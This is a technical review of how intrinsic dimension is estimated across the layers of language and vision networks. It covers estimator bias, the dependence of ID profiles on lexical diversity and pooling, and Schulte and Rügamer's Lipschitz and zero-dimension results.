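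Linear measures provide a more independent comparison, though they estimate a different quantity. The late collapse in the gene-expression model EVA appears with three linear methods as well as TwoNN, so it is probably not a side effect of how TwoNN uses neighbours. But the methods don't always agree. In Pythia-6.9B, the participation ratio generally rises with depth, whereas the ID peaks at layer 13, and both curves could be correct.

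Local PCA could in principle test whether a distance-based peak reflects the number of directions within small neighbourhoods, but it can also flatten a peak. Binnie and colleagues point out that a neighbourhood with $k$ neighbours can never give an estimate above $k$. With 20 neighbours, a layer whose true dimension was 30 would be estimated at 20 or less, so several high-dimensional layers might form a plateau. The estimate also depends on the variance threshold. In one test with 5,000 points and 50 neighbours, two versions of the method with the same default of 0.05 gave very different results.

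### Estimators that try to correct the bias

Some estimators avoid part of the underestimation by comparing the data with point sets of known dimension. DANCo, one of the estimators in the survey, measures the distances from a point to its neighbours and the angles between the directions to them. It then samples the same number of points as the data from spheres of many dimensions, takes the same measurements, and selects the dimension that matches best. The samples have the same shortage of points as the data, so much of the resulting error cancels.

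Angles are useful because two random directions become closer to perpendicular as the dimension rises. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.32 in ten dimensions and 0.16 in 40. Another estimator, expected simplex skewness (ESS), uses this tendency more directly. In its simplest form, it forms triangles from the centre of a neighbourhood and pairs of its points, then compares each triangle's area with the area it would have if the two sides meeting at the centre were perpendicular. The average ratio approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

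In the survey's tests, most estimators performed poorly once the dimension exceeded 6, but DANCo and ESS did very well on high-dimensional point clouds. No estimator did consistently well on curved and unevenly filled clouds.

A successful correction should raise the peak of a layer profile more than the layers around it, because the bias grows with dimension. Correcting the made-up estimator from before would turn its values of 8 and 20 back into 10 and 40. The peak would become sharper, but the order of the layers would stay the same. If a corrected profile peaked at a different layer, that would suggest the clouds at different layers violate the estimators' assumptions in different ways.

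Calibration can also add errors. DANCo's correction assumes that the data resemble a sphere. Binnie and colleagues warn that such corrections can make estimates worse for data like the rotations, where the usual underestimation does not occur. The correlation integral, which tracks how the number of close pairs grows with distance, was accurate on the rotations without any correction. A calibrated value of 40 for a transformer layer would therefore mean that its neighbourhoods look like those on a 40-dimensional sphere, which does not establish that the layer has 40 dimensions.

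The estimator IDEA repeats the estimate on random subsets of the data, using fewer neighbours for smaller subsets, and fits a curve to predict the value for an unlimited sample. Applying this to each layer would show where the estimates are still rising with sample size. If the estimate at the peak is still rising but the estimates around it have levelled off, the measured height of the peak is too low. However, the prediction depends on the chosen curve, and more points don't remove the small variations in the data.

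Some methods choose a separate neighbourhood size for each point, because one size may not suit both the dense and sparse parts of a cloud. In an ID profile, however, the average size could then change from layer to layer. Researchers using these methods should plot the chosen sizes next to the ID, so that readers can see whether a rise in ID coincides with a shift to smaller neighbourhoods.

### Checks for an ID profile

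A profile is better evidence if its authors can show the following:

- The peak appears at several neighbourhood sizes, including the first and second neighbours, with a separate curve for each pair of ranks. If it appears at only some sizes, the claim should name them.
- The maximum stays within a few layers when the number of points changes. Halving both the points and the ranks keeps the distance to the compared neighbours about the same, so any remaining change comes mainly from the size of the sample.
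- Curves for different texts, models or training stages use the same ranks and the same number of points, at least in a supplementary comparison.
- The estimator gives values in the right order on artificial clouds with the same number of points, similar dimensions and a realistic amount of small variation. These clouds should include more than one shape.
- An estimator with different assumptions, such as one based on angles, gives a peak in the same layers.
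- The difference between the peak and the layers around it is larger than its variation across separate batches of inputs. Researchers should calculate the difference within each batch, because the layers share the same inputs.

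## How much does the curve depend on the inputs and on which vectors are compared?

A different choice of texts or vectors can change an ID profile even if the estimator works perfectly. Osman and colleagues collected Wikipedia passages that break off at either a noun or a preposition. They estimated the ID of the last-token vectors at each layer of Qwen3-8B, using the 64th and 128th neighbours. The noun passages had a much higher ID at nearly every layer. This difference does not by itself show that nouns have a richer representation because their meanings are more varied.

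However, the noun passages ended on more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition passages on only about 43. When the researchers used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions instead, with 400 passages for each word, the prepositions had the higher ID.

### Passages that end on the same word

The main experiment in that study varies only lexical diversity, the number of different final words in a set of passages. Each passage contains three full Wikipedia sentences and the start of a fourth, which breaks off at a chosen noun. Every set has 10,000 passages, but the number of different nouns ranges from 1 to 10,000 in eleven steps. Nouns within a set are equally common, so with 250 nouns, each ends 40 passages. The text before the noun always differs. The team ran GRIDE at six neighbourhood sizes, from ranks 8 and 16 up to ranks 256 and 512.

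At every neighbourhood size, the sets with few nouns had a low ID and the sets with many nouns had a high one. More nouns meant a lower ID within the low-ID group but a higher ID within the high-ID group, until the curves in the high-ID group became almost indistinguishable. At each size, one set belonged to neither group. Its curve started near the low-ID sets in the early layers and joined the high-ID sets by the end of the network.

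Osman and colleagues explain all this by counting neighbours. Let $N$ be the number of passages and $n$ the number of nouns, so each noun ends $m = N/n$ passages. Suppose that passages with the same final noun lie closer to each other than to any other passages. The $m-1$ nearest neighbours of each passage then end on its own noun, and all the others end on different nouns. For GRIDE's two ranks, $n_1$ and $n_2 = 2n_1$, this leaves three possibilities:

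- If $n_2 < m$, both neighbours end on the same noun as the passage. The estimate describes how the representation of one noun varies with its context, which the paper calls the local regime.
- If $n_1 \ge m$, both neighbours end on other nouns. The estimate describes how the nouns are arranged relative to each other, the global regime.
- Otherwise, the nearer neighbour ends on the same noun and the farther one does not, so the estimate mixes the two.

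The switch therefore begins when $n_2 = m$, or equivalently when the number of nouns is

$$n = \frac{N}{n_2}$$

Nothing in this formula has to be fitted to the data. With 10,000 passages, it gives these values:

| Ranks compared | Number of nouns at which the switch begins | Tested set in the mixed range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 625 | 1,000 nouns |
| 16 and 32 | 313 | 500 nouns |
| 32 and 64 | 156 | 250 nouns |
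| 64 and 128 | 78 | 100 nouns |
| 128 and 256 | 39 | 50 nouns |
| 256 and 512 | 20 | 25 nouns |

If the argument is right, the regime should depend only on the ratio $n_2/m$. When the team plotted ID against this ratio, all six neighbourhood sizes gave nearly the same curve, which rose through the predicted point. The switch also occurred where predicted in the seven other models, which included Llama-3-8B and four sizes of Pythia. It stayed in the same place when the team used the MLE instead of GRIDE, and when they used final words from several parts of speech.

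The formula also explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions. Each of the 43 prepositions ends about 230 passages on average, while each of the 2,600 nouns ends about four, so the 128th neighbour usually ends on the same word only for prepositions. The first comparison was therefore mostly between variation within single prepositions and variation among many nouns. In the matched comparison, each word ends 400 passages, so both estimates are in the local regime.

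It is less clear why the ID falls as nouns are added in the local regime. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cloud for each noun lets the estimator capture more of the noun's variation across contexts. The bias from the cloud's edges could have the same effect, even if every noun's cloud had the same true dimension. With 25 nouns, the 16th neighbour is the 16th of about 400 points in a noun's cloud, whereas with a single noun it is the 16th of 10,000. The neighbour is therefore much closer, relative to the size of the cloud, when there is a single noun, so the edges lower the estimate less.

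### Same-word neighbours become rarer in late layers

The argument depends on passages with the same final noun staying close together. To test this, the researchers counted how many of each passage's $m-1$ nearest neighbours ended on the same noun. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the share was close to 1 for every set. It fell in the later layers, most of all in the sets with many nouns, where it reached about 0.2 to 0.4 by the last layer. This is still far above the roughly $1/n$ expected by chance.

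In the mixed sets, the ID profile has a second, sharper peak in the late layers. Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact of the switch from the local to the global regime. This could happen through the distance ratios that GRIDE uses to estimate ID. In a 20-dimensional cloud, the 64th neighbour is normally only 3.6% farther away than the 32nd. A gap between two nouns' clouds could make it 14% farther away, and GRIDE would then estimate about 5 dimensions. As the clouds of different nouns begin to overlap in later layers, the gap closes and the estimate rises, even if each noun's cloud keeps the same dimension.

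The central peak, by contrast, appears in both regimes and changes little with neighbourhood size, so it can't come from the switch between the regimes. This is some of the best evidence that the peak reflects how the models organise text, although all these passages are from English Wikipedia.

### Ordinary text mixes the two regimes

In ordinary text, some final words are more common than others. Cheng and colleagues typically compared the 32nd and 64th neighbours among 10,000 texts that could end on any word. If 600 of those texts end on the same word, each can have 64 nearest neighbours that also end on it. If only 10 do, most of each one's 64 neighbours must end on other words. A single estimate for the layer therefore combines points in the local regime with points in the global one.

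Zipf's law gives a rough idea of the mix. Under this law, the most common word makes up about 10% of a text, the second most common 5%, the third 3.3%, and so on. Among 10,000 texts, each of the 15 most common words would then end at least 65 texts, and together they would end about a third of the texts. For that third, both neighbours could end on the same word as the text itself. The share would be about 64% with TwoNN, which needs only two same-word neighbours, and about 18% with the 128th and 256th neighbours, which Cheng and colleagues used for Mistral on the Pile. Changing the neighbourhood size therefore also changes how much of the estimate describes variation within single words.

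Such a mix can change with depth. Suppose a third of the texts are in same-word clusters with 10 dimensions and the rest are in regions with 30. GRIDE would then give about 18 for the whole cloud. If the clusters dissolved in a later layer, leaving all the texts in 30-dimensional regions, the estimate would rise to 30. This could contribute to the rise in ID that many language models show near the output. It is less likely to explain the central peak, because in Qwen3-8B the share of same-word neighbours hardly changes before the later layers.

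These clusters also affect how to interpret the high information imbalance that Cheng and colleagues found between the peak and the first layer. Qwen3-8B still groups texts by their final word in its middle layers, at least when they end on nouns. If the models Cheng and colleagues tested do too, the high imbalance doesn't mean that this grouping is lost, and it must come mainly from texts with rarer final words. If a word ends 600 texts, completely reordering them within their cluster would give an average rank of about 300, or an imbalance of only 0.06.

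The peak largely disappears when Cheng and colleagues shuffle their texts. Lexical diversity doesn't explain this, because shuffling keeps every word's frequency the same. A word that ends 600 ordinary texts will also end about 600 shuffled ones, so both sets have about the same number of different final words.

This rules out a difference in the number of final words, but shuffling could still change how tightly texts with the same final word cluster, and so how many of a text's neighbours share that word. The neighbour ranks often differ too. By the same rough calculation, the share of texts that could be in the local regime for Llama on WikiText-103 is 26% for ordinary text and 40% for shuffled text. Counting same-word neighbours at each layer for both kinds of text would show how much this matters.

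### The curve changes with sentence structure

Baroni and colleagues also found the central peak with 100-word passages, five times as long as Cheng and colleagues' main sequences, so the peak isn't specific to very short texts. Each passage starts at the beginning of a sentence but can end partway through one.

The ID was much lower with their artificial sentences. It was highest for the 100-word passages, lower for the 18-word sentences with four clauses, and lower still for two sets with sentences of 8 and about 13 words. Baroni and colleagues note that the ID largely follows text length. But variety may matter more than length, because an artificial sentence has only a few positions where words can change. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results when they lengthened their ordinary sequences from 20 to 128 tokens.

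The comparison between nested and flat sentences controls for this variety, because the two versions differ only in whether "that" or "and" joins the clauses. The last word is one of 65 verbs, so each verb ends about 150 of the 10,000 sentences in a group. TwoNN needs only two neighbours, so both estimates are probably in the local regime wherever sentences with the same final verb cluster together. A difference in lexical diversity therefore can't explain why the nested sentences have a higher ID from around the peak onwards. Replacing "and" with "or" also raised the ID in five of the six models, though less than "that" did. The researchers suggest that "or" makes the meaning more complex by introducing alternatives.

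Before the peak, sentences with a clause in the middle had a higher ID than the versions with the clause at the end, but after the peak they had a lower ID in four of the six models. Baroni and colleagues point out that in "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", the final word is inside the nested clause, so its vector may still carry information about the nested structure. A last-token ID may therefore depend on the grammatical position of the last word as well as on the complexity of the whole sentence.

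The final word makes another of the paper's comparisons harder to interpret. Sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters" had a lower ID than sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The first kind also had a clear peak in the same layers as ordinary text, but the second kind did not. The paper attributes the difference in ID to the second structure being more complex. But the first kind always ends on a noun and the second on a verb, so the type of final word could affect both the level and the shape of the curve.

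A central peak is typical of varied running text, but in the set with ambiguous sentences, the ID generally falls with depth. These sentences end on nouns, adverbs or adjectives, and Baroni and colleagues think this variation may shape the curve. The difference in ID between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences is easier to interpret, because both versions of a sentence have the same ending.

### Four kinds of point cloud

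The other major choice is which vectors to include. Some researchers use one vector per input, either the last token's or the mean over all tokens, while others use all the token vectors from a single text. *Less is More* (2025) samples tokens from a whole dataset, after removing duplicate vectors.

| Point cloud | What varies between points | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many texts | Final word and preceding context | Texts can cluster by final word |
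| Mean-pooled vectors of many sequences | Average content of each sequence | Averaging weakens differences between positions |
| All tokens of one text | Word, position and local context | Tokens share a topic and influence each other |
| Tokens from many texts | Word, context and topic | A single average can hide large local differences |

Mean pooling emphasises whatever a sequence's positions have in common. If 100 positions vary independently, their average varies only a tenth as much as each position does. A feature shared by all the positions, such as the topic of a text or the family of a protein, keeps its full size. Pooling can therefore change both the ID and which inputs are neighbours.

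Valeriani and colleagues tested the effect of pooling in Wide-ResNet28-8, a convolutional network, using small photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared the ID of the full set of activations with the ID after averaging over all positions in the image. The pooled ID was lower, especially in the early layers, but both profiles had the same hump. They think the early drop was larger because pooling leaves only 16 numbers after the first block and 128 to 512 later. This problem should be smaller in transformers because their vectors are long and have the same length at every layer.

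But this test doesn't show that pooling preserves the shape of a transformer's profile. Attention can copy information about the whole text into many positions, and the amount of copying may change with depth. If information about the topic spread from a few tokens to all of them, the pooled vectors would vary much more by topic, even if the last token's vector already contained that information. Estimating the pooled and last-token profiles of one language model on the same texts would be a more direct test.

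*Less is More* samples 60,000 token vectors from across a dataset at the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and applies TwoNN separately to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token. The estimates vary widely from token to token, which a single average would hide. After extra training on a collection of dialogues, the average dimension fell clearly for other dialogues from that collection but barely changed for Wikipedia or Reddit text. The ID of the same layer can therefore depend on how closely the inputs resemble a model's training data.

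### Why shuffling can raise or lower the ID

Shuffling lowers the ID across the last tokens of many texts but raises it among the tokens of one text. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both effects with the same text collection and the same model, Llama-3-8B, so the opposite results don't come from differences between the two research groups' models or text collections. For the comparison between texts, they used the last-token vector of a short sequence from the middle of each text. For the comparison within a text, they used all 1,024 tokens of one text.

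They think the ID falls across texts because shuffled texts are less likely to share meaning. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation for the rise within a text, which is that sharing less meaning raises the ID.

A different account fits both results. Suppose the word at a position and its immediate surroundings can vary in 10 independent ways, and the overall meaning of a text in 20 more. The last tokens of ordinary texts then form a cloud with about 30 dimensions. Shuffling leaves little overall meaning to represent, so the ID falls towards 10. Within one ordinary text, the overall meaning is nearly constant, and grammar and topic limit which words occur together, so its tokens might vary in only six ways. Shuffling removes those limits, and the ID rises towards 10.

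These numbers are invented, but if the account is right, shuffling should bring the IDs of the two kinds of cloud closer together, since both would then contain random words in random contexts. A fair test would use the same number of points, the same neighbour ranks and the same context length for both clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues report IDs of around 40 across ordinary texts and around 10 within one text, which fits the account's starting point.

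A second experiment shows that the ID within a text rises even when only some of the word order is destroyed. The team replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in WikiText passages with random unrelated ones and left the other words in place. The average ID rose with the share of replaced words, visibly at 10%, and usually levelled off at around 40 to 60%. The gaps were largest in roughly layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29 of Llama's 32 layers, so they weren't limited to the peak.

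### Dimension and surprise within a text

Texts that are harder for a model to predict also tend to have a higher within-text ID. Across the 2,244 texts, the logarithm of the ID correlated positively with average surprisal in all four models, starting in the early layers. For OPT, the rank correlation across single texts was 0.69 when ID was estimated with TwoNN and 0.73 when it was estimated from the 4th and 8th neighbours. Cheng and colleagues found a negative correlation between peak height and surprisal, but they compared models and text collections, not individual texts. A better model could have a higher ID measured across texts even if harder texts have a higher within-text ID for any one model.

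Viswanathan and colleagues propose a mathematical reason for the link with surprise. The model converts the last layer's vectors into scores for the next token, then into probabilities. In a simplified case where every possible distribution over $D$ outcomes is equally likely, the expected entropy is about $\log D - 0.42$ for large $D$, so more dimensions mean more uncertainty. This need not hold for a real model. If a model confidently predicts a different word at each position, its scores can vary in many directions even though each prediction has low entropy.

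In Llama, the link is also weaker than the correlation with final surprisal suggests. The team used small trained maps to convert each layer's vectors into next-token predictions and measured their entropy. In GPT-2 and in the middle and later layers of Pythia, texts with a higher ID had more uncertain predictions. Around layer 20 of Llama, this relationship reversed, with a correlation of about −0.5. The ID within a text is therefore not a general measure of a layer's uncertainty about the next token.

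Within-text ID still varies enough to distinguish some kinds of text. On three datasets, a linear classifier that received only the within-text ID at each layer of Llama identified malicious prompts with 90 to 94% accuracy. Most of these prompts had 500 to 1,000 tokens. With only 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy fell to between 60 and 89%. In one dataset, the harmless examples came from the Pile and the attacks came from another collection, so the classifier may have partly relied on differences in source or style.

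### Why entropy can dip where ID peaks

In the middle layers of many language models, ID across texts peaks while the matrix entropy across the tokens of a single text dips. This can happen if attention spreads information about the whole text to all of its tokens, which makes the tokens within a text more alike and the texts more different from each other.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Viswanathan and colleagues found an early or middle peak in ID even among the tokens of one text. The rest may come from how the two measures treat unusually long vectors. Suppose a text has 1,024 tokens and one token's vector is 50 times as long as the others. If the average vector isn't subtracted first, that token accounts for about 71% of the total squared length. If the other vectors were spread evenly over 100 directions, $e^H$ would fall from about 100 to 7. A neighbour-based ID would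 hardly change, since the token is only one point in 1,024. If such vectors are most prominent in the middle layers, entropy could dip there without any loss of local dimension.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, removed these tokens before measuring dimension. They analysed 96 long books, papers and government reports with eight trained models, usually taking the first 16,384 tokens of each document. They dropped the first 16 positions and any token whose vector was more than eight times as long as the median. They then calculated two quantities for each document at each layer. One is the participation ratio of the document's token vectors, written $d_C$. The other measures how far the document is from the others relative to the spread of its own tokens:

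$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the document's token vectors, and $\delta$ is the difference between their average and the average over the other documents.

In the trained models, $u$ rose quickly in the early layers and then more slowly, while $d_C$ rose slightly and then gradually declined. Documents therefore moved apart relative to the spread within them, but the number of directions within a document changed little. The growth in $u$ fits the idea that information about the whole text spreads to its tokens, but it doesn't explain the ID peak across texts, because $u$ measures how far apart documents are, not how many independent ways they differ.

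The lack of a deep dip in $d_C$ suggests that unusually long vectors may cause much of the dip in entropy, but the two results come from different measures, models and texts. Repeating the entropy measurement with and without the tokens that have these vectors would show whether they do.

Song and colleagues connect the slight rise and fall of $d_C$ with published ID profiles. The connection is loose because $d_C$ counts linear directions within a document, while most of those profiles use distances between neighbouring inputs. In the second half of the network, $d_C$ is typically about 117, compared with around 10 for Viswanathan and colleagues' within-text IDs.

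The "phases" in this paper are regions of a graph of $d_C$ against $u$ that separate trained networks from untrained ones, not successive stages of processing. The trained models typically entered their region about 11% of the way through the network and stayed there, so these two quantities do not mark a separate abstraction phase in the middle layers.

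## Can the dimension of a representation rise with depth at all?

Better texts and estimators would not help if the true dimension of a representation can never rise with depth. At the AISTATS conference in May 2026, Schulte and Rügamer proved that the layers of most neural networks can preserve or lower the dimension of a point cloud but cannot raise it. Yet estimates rise in the early layers of almost every trained network that researchers have measured. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, even as a guide to which layers have a higher dimension.

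### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The proof depends on a limit to how far a layer can stretch distances. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of points. With $L = 10$, two points can end up at most ten times as far apart as they started. Schulte and Rügamer list the components that have this property: matrix multiplications, convolutions, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), pooling, residual additions and the usual normalisation steps. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz.

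The pointwise dimension describes how quickly the probability inside a small ball shrinks with its radius. Suppose a ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ contains a share $\rho^d$ of the cloud, so the dimension at $x$ is $d$. The layer moves $x$ to $y$, and everything in the ball lands within $L\rho$ of $y$. A ball of radius $r = L\rho$ around $y$ must therefore contain at least $\rho^d = (r/L)^d$ of the new cloud. Writing $\mu$ for probabilities before the layer and $\nu$ for probabilities after it, the general version is

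$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y, L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \;\le\; \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho + \log L}$$

The inequality has this direction because the logarithm of a small radius is negative. As $\rho$ shrinks towards zero, $\log \rho$ goes to minus infinity and the fixed number $\log L$ becomes negligible. In the limit, the left side is the dimension at $y$ and the right side is the dimension at $x$. The dimension can fall because points from elsewhere may also land near $y$, as when a projection flattens a sheet onto a line.

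Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, which depends on how many small pieces it takes to cover a set. For example, if a thread of length 1 is divided into 1,000 equal pieces, a layer with $L = 10$ maps each piece to a set with a diameter of at most 0.01, and together these sets cover less than 8% of a unit square. With a million pieces, the limit drops below 0.01%, so the thread can't fill the square. Some continuous curves pass through every point of a square, but only because they stretch short distances by factors that grow without limit.

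Standard attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, but Schulte and Rügamer point out that it is Lipschitz on any bounded set. This limitation is probably minor, because models such as Llama normalise their vectors just before each attention step, which keeps the inputs bounded.

If the true dimension never rises but the estimate does, the estimator's error must change from layer to layer, so the estimates can't be treated as consistent lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer also considered whether the rise could come from mixing manifolds of different dimensions, such as one for each kind of object. But the theorem applies to each manifold separately, and in the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimates still rose for single categories of photographs. They propose a minimum test for any future estimator, which is that its estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network.

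### Where the theorem applies in full

The theorem fully covers the convolutional networks in which Ansuini and colleagues found their hunchback profile, so the early rise in these networks cannot be a rise in the true dimension. The researchers recorded all the numbers in a layer, and the network computes each recorded layer entirely from the previous recorded one. Photographs also come from continuous patterns of light, so their dimension at very small distances is meaningful.

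The mismatch can appear within a single step of a network. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU steps multiplied the estimated dimension by 1.16 ± 0.19 in networks trained on small images. ReLU has $L = 1$, so it never moves two points farther apart. The estimate can therefore rise just because some distances shrink more than others.

The rise is not limited to estimators that use only distances, either. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) revised DANCo, which calibrates distances and angles on artificial point clouds. In four trained convolutional networks, estimates from one version of the revised estimator rose and fell much as those from TwoNN and the MLE did. The version that also required the average angle to match gave estimates 100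 to 214 dimensions lower at the peak, so the height of the rise depends heavily on the calibration.

### A last-token vector is only part of a layer

The theorem compares a layer's output vector with the vector the layer computes it from. Studies of language models usually record only the last token's vector. Schulte and Rügamer note that a model computes this vector from the previous layer's vectors at every position up to the last, but they still apply the theorem to profiles of last-token vectors. The theorem does not justify this, because the previous layer's last-token vector is only part of the input.

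A two-token example shows how the recorded dimension can rise. Suppose the first token's vector contains a number $a$ and the last token's vector contains a number $b$, where $a$ and $b$ vary continuously and independently. An attention step then copies $a$ into an unused entry of the last token's vector:

| | First token | Last token | Dimension of the last token's vectors | Dimension of both tokens' vectors together |
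|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | $a$ | $(b, 0)$ | 1 | 2 |
| After attention | $a$ | $(b, a)$ | 2 | 2 |

The dimension of the last token's vectors has doubled, and an estimator that shows this is correct. The theorem still holds for the whole sequence, so the last token's vectors can never have a higher dimension than all the vectors of the previous layer taken together. Below that limit, the recorded dimension can rise and fall.

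Vision transformers provide an example with continuous inputs. Schulte and Rügamer also measured these models, using the vector of a class token that collects information about the image. Before the first attention step, this vector is the same for every image, so its cloud is a single point with dimension zero. After that step, the vector depends on the image, so a rise from zero is almost unavoidable in practice, even though the theorem applies to the network as a whole.

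Mean pooling loses information too, and the pooled dimension can rise even without attention. Suppose two positions contain the numbers $a$ and $b$, so the mean-pooled vector is $(a+b)/2$ and has dimension 1. A feed-forward step that adds the square of each number as a second entry makes the pooled vector

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2},\; \frac{a^2+b^2}{2}\right)$$

The two entries can vary independently, so the dimension is now 2. So the theorem is consistent with the early peaks and final rises that Valeriani and colleagues found in mean-pooled representations of proteins and images.

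In the token clouds of Vallisa and colleagues, the ID of closed-class words, such as prepositions and articles, rises and falls earlier than that of open-class words, such as nouns. They attribute the rises and falls to changes in which words are neighbours. The early rise would make sense if attention causes it. There are few different closed-class words, so their vectors can differ in only a few ways until attention brings in information from the surrounding text.

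There are two ways researchers could test how much of a language model's ID peak comes from attention. They could join the vectors at all positions into one long vector, which would have 81,920 entries for a 20-token text in a model with 4,096 entries per token. Each layer's long vector is a function of the previous layer's, so information from other positions could not explain a rise in its estimated ID. They could also replace a layer's attention output with its average over many texts, so that the layer's last-token vector depends only on the previous layer's last-token vector. Any rise that remained could not be a rise in the true dimension, while a rise that disappeared would have come from the information attention had supplied.

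### Texts have dimension zero at every layer

Schulte and Rügamer's second result applies only to models that read tokens. A vocabulary is finite and every text has a finite length, so the set of possible texts is countable, meaning that they could all appear in one numbered list. A model assigns one vector to each text at a given layer, so the set of possible vectors is countable too.

Take a text that occurs with probability $c$. Any ball around its vector contains at least that much probability, however small the ball becomes. The pointwise dimension is therefore at most

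$$\lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log c}{\log r} = 0$$

because the numerator stays fixed while the denominator grows without limit. A dimension cannot be negative, so it is exactly zero. The Hausdorff dimension is also zero, and both results hold for the embeddings and for every later layer.

Digital images are also finite in number, since each pixel can take only a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer treat digital images as rounded versions of something continuous. They see no similar continuum behind words, because there are no intermediate values between one token and another.

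The zero-dimension result weakens the first theorem as an objection to ID profiles of language models. For texts, the theorem implies only that zero is not greater than zero. By this definition, an ID profile that rises from 10 to 30 is wrong at both layers, and so is one that stays at 10 or falls to 5, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of the three. The test that Schulte and Rügamer propose for new estimators has the same problem, because an estimator that returned zero for every set of texts would pass and always be right.

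The zero also appears only at distances far too small for any experiment to resolve. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens, most of them nonsense. Measuring a dimension of zero would require a ball small enough to exclude nearly all the probability of other texts. A study with 10,000 texts can measure only how probability changes over much larger distances.

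### Dimension at a finite distance

A finite set can have a useful dimension if we measure it over a range of distances instead of taking the distance to zero, though the value depends on the distances used. Consider 10,000 points on a flat 100-by-100 grid with a spacing of 1. The strict dimension is zero. But a point near the middle has 317 grid points within a distance of 10, counting itself, and 1,257 within a distance of 20. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 3.97, and since $2^{1.99} \approx 3.97$, the grid has a dimension of about 1.99 over those distances. At distances below 1, each point has only itself within range, so the dimension there is zero.

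Several mathematical definitions take this approach:

- *Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) defines a dimension at a scale $\epsilon$ by comparing how many points lie within reach at two different distances.
- *Metric Space Spread, Intrinsic Dimension and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) uses a quantity called spread, which measures how many distinct points a set seems to contain at a given resolution. The dimension at that resolution is the rate at which this number grows as finer detail becomes visible.
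- *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (2022) deals with data that have a smallest possible distance, where the usual limit is not well defined. Its estimator requires the user to choose the scale.

Cheng and colleagues chose GRIDE because it shows how the ID depends on scale, so their measurements fit this approach. Their definition of ID fits less well, because they describe it as the dimension of a manifold on which the data lie. The objection therefore applies more to that definition than to their measurements. Ansuini and colleagues had already written that the ID of real data "always depends on the scale" of the analysis. A reviewer of their paper went further, suggesting that the true dimension of real images may be infinite, with only an effective dimension that depends on noise and sample size.

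A Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension measured at a finite distance. If a layer stretches the earlier thread from length 1 to length 10 and folds it into ten parallel rows, 0.1 apart, inside a unit square, the thread's true dimension is still 1. But at distances well above 0.1, a ball contains parts of several rows, and the length of thread inside it grows roughly with the square of the radius, so the dimension at those distances has risen from 1 to 2.

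The proof fails at finite distances because the factor $L^{-d}$, which disappears in the limit, still matters there. The proof guarantees only that a ball of radius $r$ around $y$ contains at least $(r/L)^d$ of the new cloud. With $d = 20$ and $L = 10$, this is $10^{-20} \times r^{20}$. A study with 10,000 points can only examine balls that contain at least about one ten-thousandth of the cloud, so this guarantee rules out almost nothing.

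Amplifying small variations has the same effect as stretching the thread. Suppose a Gaussian cloud varies strongly in 20 directions and a tenth as much in 20 more. By a rough calculation for 10,000 points, the weak directions account for only a few per cent of the squared distance between nearest neighbours, so the estimated dimension is close to what it would be without them. If a layer amplified the weak variations tenfold, the cloud would vary equally in all 40 directions, and the estimate would rise substantially even though the true dimension was already 40.

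Shrinking a few dominant directions can also raise the estimated dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives an early version of both the objection and this reply in an appendix. It calls a rise with depth "impossible for continuous smooth manifolds", then explains that the estimate can still rise when a network shrinks one dominant coordinate, as in Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment.

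The same appendix describes a case with no rise. The researchers trained a convolutional network on artificial data in which random rules turn each class into combinations of simpler features, level by level. They estimated dimension from how quickly the average distance to a nearest neighbour shrank as they added points. The estimate fell steadily with depth, which they attribute to the lack of irrelevant directions in the data. These data are discrete, so their strict dimension is zero at every layer, but the estimate can still change because it is made at finite distances.

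Falls in an ID profile need the same care as rises. If a layer adds an update $g(x)$ to its input $x$, and $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $K$ below 1, then

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \ge (1-K)\,\|x-y\|$$

Schulte and Rügamer prove that any layer with limits on both stretching and shrinking preserves the true dimension of the whole state, because it cannot collapse any direction completely. They consider this a minor case because networks do not guarantee the limit on shrinking. Such a layer can still make some directions so small that an estimator stops detecting them. The estimated ID would then fall although no information had been lost.

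Because the estimate uses a finite distance, a rise in estimated dimension from 10 to 30 means only that more directions vary enough to affect the distances between neighbours. Some of these directions may contain new information from other tokens, while others may have been present in the previous layer but varied too little to count. The estimate cannot separate the two, and sampling error can still distort it.

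### What changes the distances between neighbours

After rejecting ID as the explanation for the curves, Schulte and Rügamer looked for another. They measured the distances between last-token vectors for 10,000 prompts in each of their three language models. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about the same amount as those to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, which lowered the estimate again.

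They tested several possible reasons for the growing distances between neighbours. The number of entries in the vectors can't explain the growth, because it is the same at every layer. They also ruled out cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, because its average hardly changed with depth. It stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. The average length of the vectors grew in much the same pattern as the distances, so they consider it the likely cause.

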